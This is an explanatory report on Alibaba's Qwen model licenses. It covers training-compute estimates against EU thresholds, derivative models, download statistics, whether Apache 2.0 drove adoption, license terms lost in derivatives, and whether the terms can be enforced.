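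Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used to train Qwen3, so outsiders commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two when the model produces its output and about four when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

*Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, gives the figures for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters and which Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens:

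6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations

That is just under half the threshold. Using the total of 235 billion parameters instead of 22 billion would give 5.1 × 10²⁵, about five times the threshold. The Commission's guidelines use the total only for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Qwen3-235B-A22B is not dense, and the threshold applies to operations that the computers actually perform.

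The estimate is probably somewhat low. It leaves out fine-tuning and other later training. It also leaves out the generation of synthetic data, which the European Commission counts if the data isn't public, including any text the developer generated and then discarded. Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models to generate trillions of tokens for Qwen3. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so 5 trillion tokens from a 72-billion-parameter model would add about 0.7 × 10²⁴ operations. To bring the total to the threshold through synthetic data alone, Alibaba would have had to generate about 36 trillion tokens with a model of that size, as many as in the entire training set. Qwen3-235B-A22B is therefore very likely below the threshold, although the Commission can still designate a model below it as a systemic risk.

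Qwen3.8-Max probably took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. With 95 billion active parameters, it would pass that threshold after about 17.5 trillion training tokens, less than half as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. If it did pass the threshold, it would not have qualified for the exemption even under Apache 2.0, unless Alibaba persuaded the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk.

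## What did the licenses change for people who build on Qwen?

Alibaba's terms also apply to fine-tuned versions of its models, so they can determine what a developer is able to sell.

### How a license follows a model

Sea AI Lab, the research arm of a Singaporean internet company, built Sailor-0.5B, a model for Southeast Asian languages, from the smallest Qwen1.5 model. Sailor's files include Alibaba Cloud's Tongyi Qianwen Research License, which allows only non-commercial use. Sea AI Lab can't lift that limit, so a Thai retailer that wants to use Sailor in a customer-service chatbot needs a license from Alibaba Cloud.

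The Chinese lab DeepSeek had more freedom in January 2025, when it made smaller versions of its reasoning model R1. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on answers generated by R1, then released the results under the MIT license. Apache 2.0 let DeepSeek choose its own terms for its modifications, provided it kept Alibaba's notices. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts downloads of the 32B version at 24.7 million by May 2026, slightly more than Alibaba's own Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

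The Qwen2.5 sizes that DeepSeek used for its distilled models all had Apache 2.0 licenses. For the largest distilled model, DeepSeek chose Meta's 70B Llama over Qwen's 72B. Qwen's license may have been a reason, but Llama's license also has a user threshold.

The search company Jina AI built jina-embeddings-v4 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model turns text and images into lists of numbers, which search software compares to find documents with similar meanings. Jina at first released it under a Creative Commons non-commercial license. Jina AI's *Jina Embeddings v4* calls this an error and gives the Qwen Research License as the correct one. A village museum that offers a free public search of its photographs could probably use the model under the Creative Commons license, but the Qwen license allows only research and evaluation.

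Jina could not offer businesses a license to run the downloaded weights on their own machines. Jina AI states that "no commercial license is available", but it offers the model through its API and the Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud marketplaces. Selling access is a commercial use, so Jina presumably has a separate agreement with Alibaba Cloud.

Another developer, racineai, later built a document-search model on Qwen's newer 4B image-and-text model, which has an Apache 2.0 license. The developer released its model under the same license and, in the announcement, presented the right to use it commercially as an advantage over Jina's model.

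### How many people build on Qwen?

Qwen had more than 600 million downloads and over 170,000 derivative models in November 2025, according to a profile from the World Internet Conference, an organization that Alibaba helped to found. By August 2026, Alibaba was reporting more than 3 billion downloads, about five times as many, and 300,000 derivatives. Rai describes the 3 billion as downloads from the previous six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), a China Daily article that a Chinese trade body republished, describes it as a cumulative total across all platforms, which fits the November figure better.

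Most independent counts come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In its August 2026 report, which CCPIT summarizes, Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on the site so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. It found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, about half of Alibaba's figure. Alibaba also distributes Qwen through its own platform, ModelScope, which may explain part of the difference.

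Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 language models and leave out other types, such as image generators. They counted 942 million Qwen downloads by March 2026, almost twice Llama's 476 million. But Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads*, counted more than 750 million in 2025 for the small Qwen2.5 models alone, which is more than Alibaba reported that November for all Qwen models since 2023. Lambert and Brand removed suspicious spikes from their older data, which probably explains some of the difference between the two counts. All the counts published in 2026 put Qwen well ahead of Llama, but the totals are rough.

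Downloads are also a poor measure of use. Hugging Face records one whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A software company whose automated tests fetch Qwen 40 times a day adds more than 14,000 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches it once and serves 2 million customers from a stored copy adds one. This inflates the counts for small models most, because programmers like to use them in tests. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report, attributes 83% of all downloads in the site's history to models under a billion parameters.

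Derivative counts measure building on Qwen more directly, but they include models that took little work to make. The AI Wire reports 28,531 Qwen conversions to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Lambert and Brand exclude these conversions and any derivative with five or fewer downloads. By their count, Qwen's share of new derivatives still rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

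Qwen's lead is smaller or absent where people use models without downloading them. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosted models, DeepSeek had the largest share of open-model traffic in January 2026, at 31%, followed by Xiaomi.

### Did Apache 2.0 cause the growth?

Qwen's share of new derivatives grew at roughly the time Alibaba moved to Apache 2.0. The share jumped in June 2024, when Alibaba adopted the license for most model sizes, but Lambert and Brand attribute that jump mostly to spam. They date Qwen's real rise from that September, when Qwen2.5 brought better models as well as more sizes under Apache 2.0.

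According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face attributes Qwen's position to its steady releases, range of sizes and Apache 2.0 license. The history of its rivals suggests that the license alone was not enough, and perhaps not even necessary, since many developers evidently accept conditions when they want a model. The French company Mistral released its popular 7B model under Apache 2.0 in 2023 and had 57% of new derivatives that December, but its share fell sharply as stronger models appeared. Meta reached 44% in August 2024 with Llama, despite a license with a user threshold and a list of banned uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that downloads on Hugging Face had been shifting away from licenses that allow any use, mainly toward licenses with acceptable-use policies.

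Model quality changed at the same time. On Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model overtook the best American one in December 2024. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, since users tend to pick the best model available. But the first Chinese model to take the lead was DeepSeek's, so that lead does not directly explain Qwen's growth.

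Apache 2.0 set Qwen apart from Llama in 2024, but the license later became less distinctive. By August 2026, Hugging Face was tracking 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters, and CCPIT reports that 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used MIT. By that point, a developer who objected to Meta's terms had plenty of alternatives to Qwen.

### What the Qwen2.5 sizes show

Qwen2.5 offers a partial test of the licenses' effect, because Alibaba released the model's sizes on the same day under different licenses. The table gives Lambert and Brand's May 2026 download counts for the instruction-tuned versions, alongside Llama models of similar size.

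| Qwen2.5 size | License | Downloads | Nearest Llama | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Apache 2.0 | 175 million | Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6 million |
| 3B | Qwen Research License | 89.4 million | Llama 3.2 3B | 42 million |
| 7B | Apache 2.0 | 133.8 million | Llama 3.1 8B | 152.4 million |
| 32B | Apache 2.0 | 22.2 million | None | |
| 72B | Qwen License | 6.7 million | Llama 3.1 70B | 21.6 million |

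The research-licensed 3B model has about half as many downloads as the 1.5B and a third fewer than the 7B, but the license may not be the reason. Llama's 3B model also has fewer downloads than both its smaller and its larger neighbor, and Meta put similar terms on all three. Developers who want the cheapest model may choose the smallest, while those who want better answers may skip to 7B or 8B. Among the Qwen2.5 models that also read images, the research-licensed 3B has more downloads than the Apache-licensed 7B, with 80 million compared to 64.6 million.

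The 72B model has less than a third of the 32B's downloads, but it is much more expensive to run. At the usual two bytes per parameter, its weights take 144 gigabytes, compared with 64 for the 32B, so it needs at least two 80-gigabyte data-center chips instead of one. Fine-tuning takes several times more memory. The license may also have put off some developers who would never have come near 100 million users. When Qwen2.5 came out, *More, Better Open Source Options*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, described both the 3B and the 72B as needing special arrangements for commercial use, although the 72B needed them only above that threshold.

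Derivative counts have the same problem. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed 73 fine-tunes that developers had declared for Qwen2.5-3B and 28 for the 72B, according to the pages for rombodawg's *Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-3b* and *Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-72b*. Ten weeks later, it listed 243 for the 7B, according to the page for SunJack's *Qwen2.5-7b-sft*.

The gap then widened. The 7B had 2,984 fine-tunes by August 2026, according to the page for spiwar's *Model Card for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, while the 72B had 54 in March 2026, according to the page for Rombo-Org's *Rombo-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-72b*. A license that requires nothing of companies with fewer than 100 million users is unlikely to explain a fifty-fold difference. Cost is a more likely explanation, since a student can fine-tune a 7B model on one rented chip.

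A cleaner test would be a model whose license changed while its weights stayed the same. In early 2025, a developer called ehartford submitted a change that would have moved Qwen2.5-3B to Apache 2.0, but three months later Qwen still listed the model under the research license.

Apache 2.0 probably helped companies that sell products built on Qwen, because Jina's case shows what they lose without it. The available derivative counts can't show how large the effect was, because a hobbyist's experiment and a commercial product each count as one.

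### Do developers keep the original terms?

A restriction affects later users only if they know about it, and many developers change or drop the license when they publish a derivative. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Among 320,065 pairs of an original model and its derivative, the stated license differed in about 48,000 (15%). Most changes were from restrictive licenses to more permissive ones. When developers changed Google's Gemma license, for example, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's list of banned uses.

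Some of these license changes are lawful, like DeepSeek's move from Apache 2.0 to MIT, but others are not. Dpredator-24's *qwen2.5-3b-daemon* labels a fine-tuned model as Apache 2.0, although the model's listed ancestor, Qwen2.5-3B, has the research license. A startup that trusted this label could sell a product without knowing it needed Alibaba Cloud's permission. Catalogs also mislabel models. Voxel51's *jinaai/jina-embeddings-v4* lists Jina's model under Apache 2.0, a license it has never had.

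Restrictions are lost even more often when a model is built into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) followed licenses from models to the software projects that use them. Only 0.4% of projects kept the obligations of licenses written for machine learning, which often ban particular uses, while 91.9% of projects that used permissively licensed models had a permissive license themselves. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced chains from training datasets through models to applications and found that 32,901 of them, or 37.5%, dropped at least one category of license. It put the survival rate of machine-learning licenses at 4.2%, about ten times the earlier estimate.

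These studies do not separate Qwen's licenses from others, and a missing notice does not prove that anyone used a model in a forbidden way. But they suggest that Apache 2.0 changed what developers did less than what they were allowed to do. Many developers were already treating restricted models as free to use, and most Qwen models now are.

### Could Alibaba enforce its terms?

Alibaba's older licenses depend on the company having rights in the weights. Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford argued in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that copyright probably protects neither a model's weights nor its output. Copyright covers human expression. Engineers choose the training data and the model's design, but nobody chooses the billions of numbers that training produces. Output has a similar problem because a program, not a person, writes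 the sentences. If a user's prompts were creative enough to earn copyright, the user would own it, not Alibaba.

The distinction matters because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. Suppose a developer accepts the 2023 license, has Qwen write 50,000 answers and posts them online, and a lab then uses them to train a rival language model. The developer may have broken its agreement with Alibaba, depending on why it posted the answers. The lab never downloaded Qwen or agreed to the license, so Alibaba would need some right in the answers themselves to stop it.

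The user threshold has a similar weakness, because a company that downloads a mislabeled derivative may never have seen Alibaba Cloud's terms. A court might not find that the company agreed to them just by using the model. Henderson and Lemley add that in the United States, federal copyright law may override some contract claims that merely recreate a right copyright law withholds.

Even if copyright covers weights, its reach over later models is unclear. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that "derivative work" is much harder to define for models than for software. A fine-tuned copy of Qwen is an easy case, but a new model trained only on Qwen's answers is harder to classify because it contains none of Alibaba's weights.

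The main reply is that a contract is often enough to bind users. A company with 100 million users has lawyers who read licenses, so it would struggle to claim it didn't know about Alibaba's. Investors and buyers also check licenses before putting money into a startup. Jina corrected its label and gave up selling a license to the weights, whether or not a court would have required it to.

Chinese law, which governs the older licenses, may give Alibaba another basis for a claim. In 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled against the maker of the B612 camera app for copying the structure and parameters of a model from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app. The court relied on unfair-competition law, not copyright. Unfair-competition law helps mainly against competitors, which are also the companies Alibaba singles out in its 2026 licenses.

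*Don't Trust the Label* advises owners who need compliance to use signed contracts or control who can download a model, because a restrictive license "is not enforcement". As of early December 2026, Alibaba has not publicly sued anyone over a Qwen license. It may have settled disputes or negotiated permissions privately, but no court is known to have decided whether the 100-million-user threshold or the old ban on training other models is binding.
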